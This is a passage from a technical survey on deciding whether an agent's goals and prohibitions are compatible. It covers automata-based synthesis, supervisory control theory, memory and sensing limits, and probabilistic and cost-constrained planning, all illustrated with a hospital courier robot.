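The game is easy to solve, but it can be very large because the size of an automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of its formula. One exponential comes from tracking the sets of requirements that the run has yet to meet, and the other from tracking the different ways in which it might still meet them. LTLf synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete, so no method avoids growth of this order in every case. De Giacomo and colleagues, in their 2026 work on incremental synthesis, report that the worst case is rare in practice, although building the automaton is still the slowest part. If the formula is short and fixed and the environment is given as a table, the method takes time polynomial in the size of the table.

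### Goals that arrive during a run

When an agent receives a new goal halfway through a run, De Giacomo and colleagues avoid most of the work of solving the whole problem again by keeping the automaton for each old goal and updating its state as the run proceeds. Each automaton's current state records everything about the past that matters for its goal. The agent builds an automaton for the new goal alone, combines it with the stored ones and solves the resulting game. If the current state of the game is outside the winning region, the new goal conflicts with the old ones.

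Suppose a courier robot is already on its way to the pharmacy when the hospital puts the ward off limits. The robot can accept the ban if it is in the lobby at the time, but if it is at the dock, the algorithm reports a clash. The robot could still deliver under its old instructions, and it learns of the clash before it chooses a route. The method doesn't determine which instruction should take priority.

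The paper compares this with another method, which rewrites each old formula to describe what remains of it. For example, after the robot has passed through the lobby, "visit the lobby and then the pharmacy" becomes "visit the pharmacy". The rewritten formula can be exponentially longer than the original, but its smallest automaton is never larger than the original's, because the original automaton accepts the same traces when started from a later state. Both methods therefore stay within 2EXPTIME, but the rewriting method wastes time rebuilding automata that the agent already had.

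The researchers wrote a program for each method and tested both on 1,230 goals, allowing an hour for each series of goals. The program that stored its automata added 892 goals, and the one that rewrote formulas added 692. In a task about keeping one plant alive, the first added all 30 goals and the second added 19. On the goals that both added, the first took an average of 9 seconds and the second took 155.

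Storing automata doesn't help if the first one is too large to build. In a task where the agent maintains a binary counter, neither program could add any goals once the counter had nine bits, because both ran out of time building the automaton for the counter's rules. In the flat-tyre task with seven or more locations, the two programs added the same number of goals before running out of memory.

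These results measure speed and provide little evidence about how often goals clash. In each task, one simple behaviour, such as always watering the plants, satisfies every goal. The proof of correctness shows that the algorithm can detect clashes, but the experiments don't test how long it takes to find one.

### Keeping some behaviour possible

Engineers who control factories and communication networks often start from a different pair of requirements: some behaviour must remain possible, and other behaviour must never happen. The controller should otherwise leave the system alone. Ramadge and Wonham founded supervisory control theory for this purpose and survey it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989).

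The theory describes a system by the strings of events it can produce. A supervisor watches the events and decides which ones to allow next. It can disable controllable events, such as starting a machine, but it can't disable uncontrollable ones, such as the machine breaking down. It also can't force an event to happen.

A set of strings is called a language. Let L be the language of everything the system can do, U the set of uncontrollable events and K a nonempty part of L that the supervisor should leave as the system's exact behaviour. Ramadge and Wonham proved that a suitable supervisor exists exactly when K meets two conditions. K must be prefix-closed, meaning that it contains every initial part of each of its strings, and it must be controllable:

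KU ∩ L ⊆ K

If the system has followed a string in K and an uncontrollable event can come next, the longer string must also be in K.

Now let A be the behaviour that must stay possible, including all its initial parts, and let R be the permitted behaviour. A supervisor has to leave the system with some language K that contains A and lies inside R. The intersection of prefix-closed controllable languages is again prefix-closed and controllable, so there is a smallest one that contains A:

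A↓ = AU* ∩ L

Here U* stands for any finite sequence of uncontrollable events, including none. A↓ contains the required strings and everything the system might do uncontrollably after starting on one of them. A suitable supervisor exists exactly when A↓ lies inside R. If it does, the supervisor can restrict the system to A↓. Conversely, any language K that a suitable supervisor produces must contain A↓ and lie inside R, so A↓ must lie inside R too.

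In the courier example, the robot's actions are controllable and the lift's two events, "works" and "fails", are not. The required behaviour is the trip "long, works, on", and the permitted behaviour is every string that keeps the robot out of the ward. A↓ must include "long, fails", because a supervisor that allows "long" can't stop the lift from failing. That string takes the robot into the ward, so no supervisor can allow the trip and also guarantee that the robot stays out of the ward.

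With the ramp, the required behaviour could be "ramp, on" instead. No uncontrollable event can interrupt this trip, so A↓ contains nothing new and a supervisor exists. The supervisor disables "short" and "long". If the hospital still requires the robot to be able to use the lift, the ramp makes no difference.

The designer can also start from the prohibition and look for the largest controllable language inside R. Wonham and Ramadge, in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language*, proved that this language is a greatest fixed point, which a computer can find in finitely many steps if finite automata describe the languages. As in the computation of Safe, the procedure repeatedly removes behaviour that uncontrollable events could turn into a breach. For the original courier, this leaves only strings of waits.

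### Possible is weaker than guaranteed

Supervisory control usually requires a supervisor to be nonblocking, which means that the system can still complete its task from every point. Like machine closure, this is weaker than a guarantee that the system will complete it. Suppose the courier's lift returns the robot to the dock when it fails, instead of taking it to the ward. A supervisor that disables "short" is then nonblocking and keeps the robot out of the ward, but the lift may fail every time, so the goal and the prohibition are still incompatible.

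Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the theory with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each door is one-way and is either for the cat or for the mouse, and the supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never be in the same room, and it must always be possible for both to return to their starting rooms. Within these limits, they should have as much freedom as possible. In the solution, either animal may leave first. If the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in its starting room and lets the cat roam the rest of the maze. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse visit only rooms it can return from.

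Requiring that a task can always be completed sometimes rules out too much useful behaviour. A designer can instead accept that some runs will get stuck, to keep more of the desired behaviour possible. *The infimal closed controllable superlanguage and its application in supervisory control* (1990) studies this trade-off and gives algorithms for computing A↓.

Designers often write a separate supervisor for each rule and let an event happen only if all of them allow it. In a factory example with three machines and a buffer, Ramadge and Wonham found that a single supervisor for all the rules needed 96 states. A few small supervisors working together had the same effect and were much easier to design.

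This doesn't always work, because two supervisors that are nonblocking separately can block the system together. In the building with the ramp, suppose one supervisor allows only "wait", "ramp" and "on", and another, meant to keep the ramp free for stretchers, allows only "wait", "short" and "on". Either one alone permits a delivery, but under both the robot can only wait at the dock. Ramadge and Wonham call the languages of two supervisors nonconflicting if every string that begins a completed task in each language also begins a completed task that is in both. These two languages conflict because "wait" begins a delivery in each, but no delivery is in both.

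Even a nonblocking supervisor can let the robot wait forever, as the filter described earlier can. De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, restrict whole strategies instead of single events. They study software agents that pursue their own goals within an organisation's rules, and define an agent's guardrail as the set of strategies that respect both the goals and the rules. For the courier, the guardrail could allow a strategy that waits a thousand times and then takes the ramp, but not one that waits forever.

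## How memory and sensing change the answer

So far, every strategy could use the whole history of the run, and the robot could always detect its current state. Real robots have limited memory and imperfect sensors. A goal and a prohibition that are compatible for one robot can be incompatible for another with the same actions in the same building but less memory or worse sensors.

A weaker agent can't tell certain histories apart, so it has to choose the same action after any two histories that look alike to it. Write view(r) for everything about the run r that the agent can use. Its strategy σ must then satisfy:

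if view(r) = view(r′), then σ(r) = σ(r′)

| Agent | What view(r) contains |
|---|---|
| unlimited memory, full sight | the whole run |
| k-reactive | the last k states and the actions between them |
| reactive | the current state |
| step-counting | the number of actions so far |
| unlimited memory, partial sight | the visible part of the whole run |

Losing memory or sight only removes strategies. It can make a compatible goal and prohibition incompatible, but never the reverse.

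### One goal and one prohibition

Dunne, Laurence and Wooldridge proved that if the environment responds only to the current state and action, memory doesn't affect whether an agent can guarantee meeting both a single goal and a single prohibition. If any agent can, a reactive agent can too.

To see why, suppose a strategy with memory guarantees both and the run ends at the goal. After each history, the strategy has a worst case, the largest number of actions it may still need. It may reach the same state after several histories and act differently each time. For each state, we pick the history that reaches it with the smallest worst case, and the reactive agent always takes the action that the strategy took after that history.

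If that worst case is N actions, every possible next state has a worst case of at most N − 1, so the worst case falls with each action until the agent reaches the goal. The agent also never enters a forbidden state, because each of its moves is one the original strategy could have made, and that strategy never risked entering one. For example, suppose a courier waits twice at the dock before taking the ramp, so its worst cases there are four, three and then two actions. The reactive version copies what the courier does last at the dock and takes the ramp at once.

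If the agent has to keep acting after it reaches the goal, it needs a safe action in each state, and that choice too depends only on the current state. But a time limit on the prohibition can change the result. Suppose the pharmacy's only exit leads into the ward, and the ban on the ward expires after a fixed number of actions. A robot that counts its actions can wait at the dock, deliver with its last action under the ban, and enter the ward after the ban expires. A reactive robot either waits at the dock forever or leaves at once and enters the ward too early.

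### Two goals

Dunne, Laurence and Wooldridge also showed that two goals can require memory. Suppose a robot starts in a lobby and has to visit both a pharmacy and a laboratory. "Left" leads to the pharmacy, "right" leads to the laboratory, and "back" returns from either room to the lobby. A robot with memory can visit both in three moves:

| Move | Where the robot is | What it remembers | Action |
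|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lobby | nothing yet | left |
| 2 | pharmacy | | back |
| 3 | lobby | it has visited the pharmacy | right |

A reactive robot could guarantee either visit alone, but it can't make the third move. When it returns to the lobby, it has to repeat its first choice, so it goes back and forth between the lobby and the pharmacy forever.

Here the robot needs to remember only one fact, but an agent that remembers only a fixed number of recent states may need to remember many. Suppose the robot starts at the far end of a corridor ten squares long that leads to the lobby, and both rooms' exits lead back to that end. When the robot returns to the lobby, its last eleven states are the same as on its first arrival, so it must remember the twelfth state back to tell which room it has visited.

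### When the environment remembers more than the agent

If the environment's response depends on the whole history, even one goal and one prohibition can require memory. Suppose a robot passes a light that is red or green and then comes to a keypad with a red and a green button. The button that matches the light opens the pharmacy, and the other opens the ward. A robot that remembers the light can guarantee a safe delivery. A reactive robot doesn't remember it and always presses the same button, so it opens the ward whenever the light is the other colour.

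Laurence and colleagues proved that deciding whether an agent can succeed in such an environment is Σ₂P-complete for a reactive agent and PSPACE-complete for an agent with unlimited memory. The reactive problem is probably easier because the agent's action in every state is fixed before the environment's outcomes are chosen, while an agent with memory can adjust its actions to earlier outcomes. If every action has only one possible outcome, both problems are NP-complete. The answers can still differ, because success may require turning left on the first visit to a state and right on the second, which a reactive agent cannot do.

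Weaker agents are worth studying because a strategy may exist but be too large to build. A strategy for an agent with unlimited memory may need a program exponentially longer than the description of the states and actions. A reactive agent needs only a table with one action per state. The table for a k-reactive agent can have up to nᵏ entries, where n is the number of state-action pairs. With 100 states and 10 actions, that is up to a billion entries for k = 3.

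For any fixed k, deciding whether a k-reactive agent can succeed is as hard as for a reactive one. Laurence and colleagues show this by replacing each state with a row of k states, so that an agent that remembers k states learns no more than where it was in the original environment.

### Agents that only count their steps

A step-counting agent, which Laurence and colleagues call "oblivious", ignores its surroundings and follows a fixed list of actions. If every action has one outcome, this is no disadvantage, because a designer can work out the whole run in advance. If actions have several outcomes, the same list has to work for every possible outcome.

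Compatibility is much harder to decide for a step-counting agent than for one that sees its current state. For an agent that sees its state, an algorithm can decide it in time proportional to the size of the environment's table. For a step-counting agent, Laurence and colleagues state, without printing the proof, that deciding whether a goal and a prohibition are compatible is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. This holds even when the environment has no memory.

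They also found that the problem is only Σ₂P-complete for a goal in an environment that responds to the whole history. This problem is easier than the PSPACE-hard one, despite the more complicated environment, because the designer states a maximum number of actions. In the PSPACE-hard problem, the algorithm has to find out whether a list of any length works. Without a maximum, the problem for environments with a memory is undecidable.

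### Two landings that look alike

Suppose a lift leaves a robot on one of two landings, A or B. The robot has to reach the pharmacy without entering the ward, and the doors are the opposite way round on the two landings:

| Landing | "left" leads to | "right" leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A | pharmacy | ward |
| B | ward | pharmacy |

The robot can also wait, and the action "on" leads from the ward to the pharmacy, where runs end. If the robot can tell the landings apart, the goal and the prohibition are compatible, because it can go left on A and right on B. If the landings look the same to it, they are incompatible, because each door leads into the ward from one of the landings and the robot can't find out which landing it is on by waiting. It can still meet either requirement alone. Going left, then taking "on" if it enters the ward, guarantees the delivery, and waiting keeps it out of the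 ward.

How much an agent must remember can also depend on what it can see. If a display shows the landing's letter only while the lift doors open, the robot has to remember the letter until it chooses a door. The result that an agent needs no memory to meet one goal and one prohibition therefore assumes that the agent can always see its current state.

### Planning over sets of possible states

An agent with partial sight can keep track of every state it might be in. If K is the set of these states, a is the agent's action and o is what it then observes, the new set is:

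Next(K, a, o) = {s′ : s′ ∈ τ(s, a) for some s ∈ K, and s′ looks like o}

The agent works out where its action could have led from each state in K and discards the states that don't fit what it sees. The remaining states form its new belief state. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *LTLf and LDLf Synthesis Under Partial Observability*, treat belief states as the states of a new game, in which the agent succeeds once every state in its belief state is a goal state. A belief state that contains any forbidden state counts as forbidden, and the game algorithm described earlier then still works.

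In the landings example, {A} and {B} are both in the winning region, but {A, B} is not, because if the agent doesn't know which landing it is on, either door might lead to the ward. An agent may therefore be unable to win even if it could win from each of its possible states when it knew which one it was in.

Any action that shrinks the set of places where the robot might be may help. If stairs lead from both landings to the same lobby, taking them turns {A, B} into {lobby} without any sensor. An agent can also act only to gain information. *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (Lang and Zanuttini, 2013) distinguishes such actions from those that change the world. Reading a sign that shows the landing's letter would reduce the set to either {A} or {B}, making the goal and the prohibition compatible again.

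Reasoning can replace some of these tests. In one of Lang and Zanuttini's examples, an agent has to get three components working. It knows that the first works exactly when the other two both do, and that at least one of those two is broken. It can conclude that the first is broken and repair it without a test. It then tests the second. If the second works, the third must be broken.

Some plans refer directly to what the agent knows, as in "if you don't know whether this part works, test it". The agent has to reason while it follows such a plan, but the plan can be exponentially shorter than one that branches only on the latest test result.

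### What partial sight costs

With n states there are 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of states. The next table shows how this affects the difficulty of planning. Its right-hand column covers environments described by facts and rules, and comes from Rintanen (2004), *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory exponential in some power of the input's size.

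| What the agent sees | Environment given as a table | Environment given by facts and rules |
|---|---|---|
| everything | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| nothing | PSPACE-hard | EXPSPACE-hard |
| some things | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

Planning with partial sensing is probably harder than planning with none, because the agent may need a different continuation for each observation instead of a single list of actions. Each continuation also has to work for a whole set of states.

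For specifications in LTLf, De Giacomo and Vardi proved that the worst case stays the same, so synthesis is still 2EXPTIME-complete with partial sight. Their first method builds the usual automaton, which may be doubly exponential in size, and then forms sets of its states, which adds a third exponential. Their second method avoids this by removing the hidden facts earlier:

1. Build a nondeterministic automaton that accepts the runs that break the specification.
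2. Erase the hidden facts from it. It now accepts a visible record if some hidden facts would make that record a violation.
3. Make the automaton deterministic.
4. Swap its accepting and non-accepting states. It now accepts the records that satisfy the specification whatever the hidden facts are.

The first and third steps can each cause exponential growth, but erasing facts causes none.

The method with the better worst case is often slower in practice. Tabajara and Vardi (2020), in *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability*, implemented both methods and found that the one that forms sets was often faster, because its automaton could be represented more efficiently. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* improves on this method by building sets only when they are needed to solve the game. It also writes each set as a single formula and merges equivalent formulas, which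 removes the third exponential. On three families of problems designed for partial observability, its program was 28 to 127 times as fast as the better of two older programs.

Hidden facts can make a problem hard because an agent may have to prepare for checks it can't see. Tabajara and Vardi use this in a proof about specifications given as nondeterministic automata. The agent has to output a long binary counter, and the environment secretly chooses one bit to check. The automaton only has to track that bit, but the agent doesn't know which one it is, so it has to get the whole counter right.

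An agent that senses less may still reach its goal but take longer. In an example from *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis*, a controller sees a signal i and then sets an output o. If a signal u is on at the last instant, o must have matched i at some point. If u is off at the last instant, i or o must have been on at some point. A controller that sees u can satisfy whichever condition applies in one step. A controller that doesn't see u has to satisfy both before it stops, which takes two steps if i is off at first. A ban on taking a second step would therefore be compatible with the goal only for the controller that sees u.

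### Why an agent can't realise a requirement

Requirements engineers face the same problem when they divide a system's duties among software, sensors and people. In *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, Letier and van Lamsweerde explain that an agent may be unable to take on a requirement because it cannot monitor a condition the requirement mentions, cannot control a variable the requirement constrains, or would have to know the future.

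Their introductory example is an autopilot that must enable reverse thrust when a plane has landed:

□(MovingOnRunway → ○ReverseThrustEnabled)

The autopilot can't observe whether the plane is moving on the runway, so Letier and van Lamsweerde require it to enable reverse thrust when it receives pulses from a wheel sensor. The sensor must send pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and the designers assume that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway.

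An autopilot that always kept reverse thrust enabled would satisfy the formula without sensing anything, so the formula would count as "realisable" under the definition used so far. Letier and van Lamsweerde's definition is stricter, because it also requires that the agent can meet the requirement without restricting its behaviour more than the requirement does. Their definition rules out a pump controller that leaves the pump switched on whatever the water level.

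Even without the stricter definition, a prohibition can rule out such a solution. Suppose that whenever the plane is in the air, reverse thrust must be off at the next instant. The autopilot now needs one setting on the runway and another in the air, but like the robot on the landings, it can't tell the two apart without a sensor. The wheel sensor makes the goal and the prohibition compatible if the designers' assumption holds. On a wet runway, though, the plane may aquaplane without its wheels turning. The autopilot can't distinguish this from flying, so the goal and the prohibition conflict again. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier treat the search for such failures as a separate part of the design work.

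The London ambulance service's dispatching software can allocate an ambulance to an incident, but it doesn't control whether the crew sets off. It also can't observe where the ambulances really are.

Letier and van Lamsweerde illustrate dependence on the future with a railway gate that should be open whenever no train will be in the crossing for the next d time units. Suppose the gate must also be closed whenever a train is in the crossing, and the controller's choice takes effect an instant after it reads its sensors. The controller would then need information about whether a train is about to enter. More accurate sensing of the present wouldn't be enough, although a sensor further up the line might give enough warning.

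They list two more causes. First, outside conditions can make the requirement impossible, as when no ambulance is near the incident or the courier's lift fails. Second, a requirement with no deadline lets an agent postpone it forever without breaking it at any particular moment. The second cause matters only under their stricter definition. A robot can guarantee "eventually P" by going to the pharmacy, even though the formula also allows it to go later.

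### When the agent may not find out

An agent may have the sensor it needs but be forbidden to use it. Suppose the robot can identify its landing only by looking through a window into the ward, and the hospital forbids this to protect the patients' privacy. The robot can meet any two of its three requirements:

| Requirements | Strategy |
|---|---|
| deliver and stay out of the ward | look, then take the door to the pharmacy |
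| deliver and don't look | go left, then on if this leads into the ward |
| stay out of the ward and don't look | wait |

It can't guarantee all three. Checking the requirements in pairs would miss this clash.

The hospital could instead forbid the robot to learn, by any means, which landing it is on. Lang and Zanuttini allow such requirements. They point out that an agent acting alone rarely has a reason to avoid knowledge, but it may have one if others can see everything it observes. In their example, opening a folder on a laptop connected to a projector shows the folder's contents to the whole room.

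A ban on knowing is stronger than the ban on looking. If the robot goes left, it can infer from arriving at the pharmacy that it was on landing A, or from arriving in the ward that it was on landing B. Going right also reveals which landing it was on. The delivery is therefore incompatible with the ban on knowing, even if the robot is allowed to enter the ward.

Forbidding an agent to know certain things makes planning harder. Lang and Zanuttini consider agents whose only actions are tests. If the agent only needs to know certain things, it can simply take every test, and deciding whether it can succeed is coNP-complete, which means that every "no" answer has a proof that can be checked quickly. If there are also things it must not know, it has to choose its tests carefully, and the problem becomes PSPACE-complete.

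## When outcomes have probabilities

The courier's goal and prohibition are incompatible because its lift may fail, however rarely. Suppose the lift fails one time in ten, independently of what happened before. A hospital that accepts some risk might replace "on every run" with "with at least a given probability".

The usual model for this is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state and the agent's action determine a probability for each possible next state. For the courier, "long" now leads to the lobby with probability 0.9 and to the ward with probability 0.1. A strategy may also be randomised, choosing each action with some probability.

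### One bound or two

The hospital could set one bound on meeting both requirements together, or a separate bound on each. With Pr_σ for the probability under strategy σ:

One joint bound: ∃σ: Pr_σ(◇P ∧ □¬W) ≥ p

Separate bounds: ∃σ: Pr_σ(◇P) ≥ a and Pr_σ(□¬W) ≥ b

In both cases a single strategy has to do everything. The courier's three basic strategies give these probabilities:

| Strategy | Reaches P | Enters W | Meets both |
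|---|---|---|---|
| wait forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "short", then "on" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "long", then "on" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The best joint probability is therefore 0.9. In a larger environment, an algorithm can find it by giving each state s a value V(s), the highest probability of success from there. For the courier, V(P) = 1, V(L) = 1 and V(W) = 0, since a robot in the ward has already broken the prohibition. At the dock, the robot picks the best of "wait", "short" and "long":

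V(D) = max{V(D), 0, 0.9}

Every number from 0.9 to 1 solves this equation, because "wait" leads back to the dock. The smallest solution is the right one, because an agent that waits forever never reaches the goal. The guaranteed version uses a least fixed point for the goal for the same reason.

A designer can also require one part on every run and set a probability for the other. *Probabilistic Timed Automata with Multiple Sure and Threshold Objectives* (2026) studies this combination for systems with clocks. The courier can take "long" to deliver on every run and stay out of the ward with probability 0.9. If it must stay out of the ward on every run, it can only wait, so its probability of delivering is 0.

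For a goal, "with probability 1" is weaker than "on every run". If a failed lift only returned the robot to the dock, a robot that kept trying would deliver with probability 1, because the probability of n failures in a row is 0.1ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. It still couldn't guarantee delivery, since the lift might fail every time. For a prohibition, the two conditions are equivalent, because any breach happens after finitely many steps, so a possible breach always has probability greater than 0.

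### What separate bounds imply together

If a strategy reaches the goal with probability at least a, it misses the goal with probability at most 1 − a. If it keeps the prohibition with probability at least b, it breaks it with probability at most 1 − b. The probability that at least one of these things goes wrong is at most the sum, so:

Pr(both) ≥ 1 − (1 − a) − (1 − b) = a + b − 1

The bound holds whether or not the two failures are independent. For the courier it is exact, because no run fails both requirements. A robot that never leaves the dock stays out of the ward, and one that leaves always delivers. If the ward had no exit, a failed lift would cause both failures at once. "Long" would then meet each requirement with probability 0.9 and both together with the same probability, although the lower bound is only 0.8.

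Separate probability bounds can look stricter than they are. In an example from *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), an agent must reach each of its goals with probability at least 0.8 and avoid a moving obstacle on the way with probability at least 0.7. Together, these bounds guarantee only a 0.5 probability of reaching any given goal without a collision. The guarantee weakens quickly as requirements are added. An agent that keeps each of ten rules with probability 0.95 may keep all ten only half the time.

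### Tossing a coin, once

Suppose the hospital wants the robot to deliver with probability at least 0.4 and to enter the ward with probability at most 0.05. No fixed choice works, since waiting never delivers, "long" enters the ward with probability 0.1, and "short" always enters it. But the robot can choose at random, taking "long" with probability q and otherwise waiting forever. It then delivers with probability q and enters the ward with probability 0.1q, so both bounds hold if q is between 0.4 and 0.5.

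The coin lowers the risk only by cancelling at least half of the deliveries. Whenever the robot does set out, the lift is as likely to fail as before.

The robot must also toss the coin only once. If it tosses again each time it is at the dock, it will eventually take "long", however small q is, so it delivers with probability 1 and enters the ward with probability 0.1. A strategy that uses the same probabilities at every visit to a state therefore can't meet both bounds, even though the environment has no memory. The robot needs to remember the result of the toss, or at least that its first step is over.

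Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, show how large a loss this can cause. They maximise the probability of reaching a goal before any forbidden state, subject to a limit on the probability of ever entering a forbidden state. In their example, the agent can stay where it is or try to reach the goal. Most attempts leave it where it is, but of those that move it, a share β lead to the forbidden state. The limit is β(1 − β), slightly less than β.

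An agent that repeats the same toss at every step either never tries, and so never succeeds, or ends up in the forbidden state with probability β, which is over the limit. An agent that tosses once, and commits to trying with probability 1 − β, stays within the limit and succeeds with probability (1 − β)². With β = 0.05, the agent that tosses once succeeds with probability of about 0.90, while an agent that repeats the toss and stays within the limit succeeds with probability 0. This difference in success probability approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

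Omidi and colleagues' method starts with one memoryless strategy and switches once, at random, to another. In a six-state example with a required safety level of 0.85, it reaches the goal with probability 0.54, compared with 0.38 for the memoryless strategy usually constructed from the same solution. The example was designed to make this gap large.

### The trade-off curve

The courier cannot deliver with probability 0.95 while keeping its probability of entering the ward to 0.05. If it takes "long" with probability q and "short" with probability s, it delivers with probability q + s and enters the ward with probability 0.1q + s, which is at least a tenth of q + s. If it delivers with probability 0.95, it therefore enters the ward with probability at least 0.095. If its probability of entering the ward must be at most 0.05, it can deliver with probability at most 0.5.

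Checking only the joint probability would miss this clash. By the formula above, a robot that met both bounds would satisfy both requirements together with probability at least 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.9, and "long" already achieves that.

The *Pareto curve* shows every such limit. It consists of the achievable pairs of probabilities in which neither can rise unless the other falls. If we write each pair as (probability of delivering, probability of staying out of the ward), the courier's curve is the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.9). Waiting gives the first endpoint, "long" gives the second, and the coin tosses give the points in between.

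*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which an agent has three actions, which reach two targets with probabilities (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). Choosing the first two actions with equal probability would give (0.3, 0.4), which is worse for both targets than the third action. The curve therefore runs from (0.6, 0) to a corner at (0.5, 0.5) and then to (0, 0.8).

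The number of corners can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of states, so no algorithm can list them all in polynomial time. Etessami and colleagues show that an algorithm can still approximate the curve to within any chosen error, in time polynomial in the size of the MDP and the inverse of that error. Checking whether a given pair is achievable takes polynomial time.

### Counting expected visits

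That check uses a linear programme, a set of linear equations and inequalities that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Its unknowns are the expected number of times the agent takes each action in each state. For every state, the expected number of departures minus the expected number of arrivals must equal the probability of starting there.

Endless waiting would make some of these numbers infinite, so for the courier we replace it with an action "stop", which takes the robot to a resting place for good. Let x_stop, x_short and x_long be the expected numbers of times the robot takes each action at the dock. The conditions from the coin-toss example become:

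x_stop + x_short + x_long = 1

x_short + x_long ≥ 0.4

x_short + 0.1 x_long ≤ 0.05

None of the unknowns may be negative. The first line requires the robot to choose one of the three actions exactly once. The second line is the goal, since both routes lead to the pharmacy, and the third limits entries into the ward. One solution is x_stop = 0.55, x_short = 0 and x_long = 0.45. The robot turns a solution into a strategy by choosing each action with probability proportional to its value, so here it takes "long" with probability 0.45.

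Etessami and colleagues proved that this works whenever each requirement is to reach a set of states that the agent can't leave. The resulting strategy needs randomness but no memory. This is consistent with the finding of Omidi and colleagues, because a robot that has stopped never gets another toss and so doesn't need to remember the earlier one. For requirements about whole runs, such as rules about order, Etessami and colleagues first combine the MDP with automata, much as in the guaranteed version. Strategies may then need memory as well.

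All of this assumes that the MDP lists every state. In the agent-design model of Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge, a program instead supplies the possible outcomes and their probabilities, which may depend on the whole history, and each run has a limited length. Deciding whether some agent succeeds with at least a given probability, a problem called stochastic agent design, is PSPACE-complete in this model.

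The guaranteed version is a special case, because when run length is limited, success with probability 1 means success on every run. Adding probabilities doesn't move the problem into a harder complexity class. The same run-by-run search works if it takes the highest value where the agent chooses and averages the values by probability where the environment does.

### Limits on expected cost

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error, usually state the prohibition as a limit on cost. A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent a reward to maximise and a separate cost whose expected total must stay below a threshold d. If entering the ward has a cost of 1 and the courier can enter only once, its expected cost is the probability that it enters.

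According to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the typical way to solve such a problem is to turn the limit into a penalty. With J_r for the expected reward of a strategy π, J_c for its expected cost and λ for the size of the penalty, the agent maximises:

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

A second calculation adjusts λ until the strategy keeps to the limit. Suppose the courier earns 1 for a delivery. Leaving out the constant λd, "long" is worth 1 − 0.1λ, "short" is worth 1 − λ and waiting is worth 0. If λ is below 10, the robot prefers "long" and goes over the limit of 0.05. If λ is above 10, it prefers to wait. At exactly 10 it is indifferent between "long", waiting and every mixture of the two, so the penalty alone gives it no reason to choose the coin over the other options.

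This is one reason to keep the prohibition separate from the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more practical reason. An agent that loses 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects to gain more elsewhere, or if it has misjudged the consequences.

An expected cost can hide rare disasters. If the robot could return to the ward repeatedly, a limit of 0.05 expected entries per run would allow either one entry in every twentieth run or fifty entries in every thousandth run. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that a designer can replace the expected cost with a measure such as conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst share of runs. Over the worst 1% of runs, the first pattern averages one entry per run and the second averages five.

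If the designer cares only about the probability that the robot enters the ward at all, each state can record whether the robot has already been there, and the designer can count only the first entry. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) also adds information to the state, which turns a problem with a bound on the probability of staying safe throughout a run into a constrained MDP.

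Discounting, which makes later costs count for less, creates another loophole. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, entering the ward at step 69 counts about half as much as entering immediately. A robot that waits that long at the dock before taking "long" has an expected discounted cost just under 0.05, even though its chance of entering the ward is still 0.1.

### Risk partway through a run

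A limit calculated at the start of a run can also apply to an average of safe and dangerous situations. Suppose the robot starts at one of two docks with equal probability. The first has a ramp that always leads to the lobby, and the second has only the lift. If the robot always takes the safer route, it enters the ward with probability 0.05 overall, but 0.1 when it starts at the second dock.

In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) require the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every history the agent may reach. If the limit at the second dock were 0.05, the robot would have to toss its coin there. It would then deliver at most half the time from that dock and 75% of the time overall.

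Under such limits the agent may have to remember how it reached its current state, because two histories that lead to the same state can leave it different amounts of acceptable risk. Memory also makes a good strategy easier to compute. Gan and Mandal proved that finding even a nearly optimal memoryless strategy is NP-hard. If the agent may use its history, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal strategy in polynomial time, as long as the strategy may exceed each limit by a small margin.

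*Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) covers specifications in which one probability bound can contain another. In its test, a robot moves on a slippery grid with unsafe edges. The robot should maximise the probability of always staying in places from which it has at least a 0.6 chance of avoiding those edges until it reaches the goal.

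In a seven-by-seven grid with a central wall, the best strategy for this specification uses the right-hand corridor. On average, it has a higher risk of reaching an unsafe edge than a strategy that uses the left-hand corridor, but it less often reaches positions where that risk is high. So the strategy with the lowest overall risk may not be the one that best avoids dangerous positions.

The paper's logic contains only a weak form of "until", which also accepts a run that stays safe forever but never reaches the goal. A courier robot that waited at the dock forever would satisfy it. The algorithm therefore handles elaborate prohibitions, but a designer who needs the robot to arrive has to require that separately.

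### Why a filter can't enforce a probability exactly

Filters that block forbidden actions, often called shields, also work less well once some risk is acceptable. Suppose the robot again starts at one of two docks with equal probability, but each dock now has both a ramp and the "short" route into the ward. The hospital accepts a 0.5 probability that the robot enters the ward. A robot that takes "short" from only one dock is within the limit, but one that takes it from both always enters the ward.

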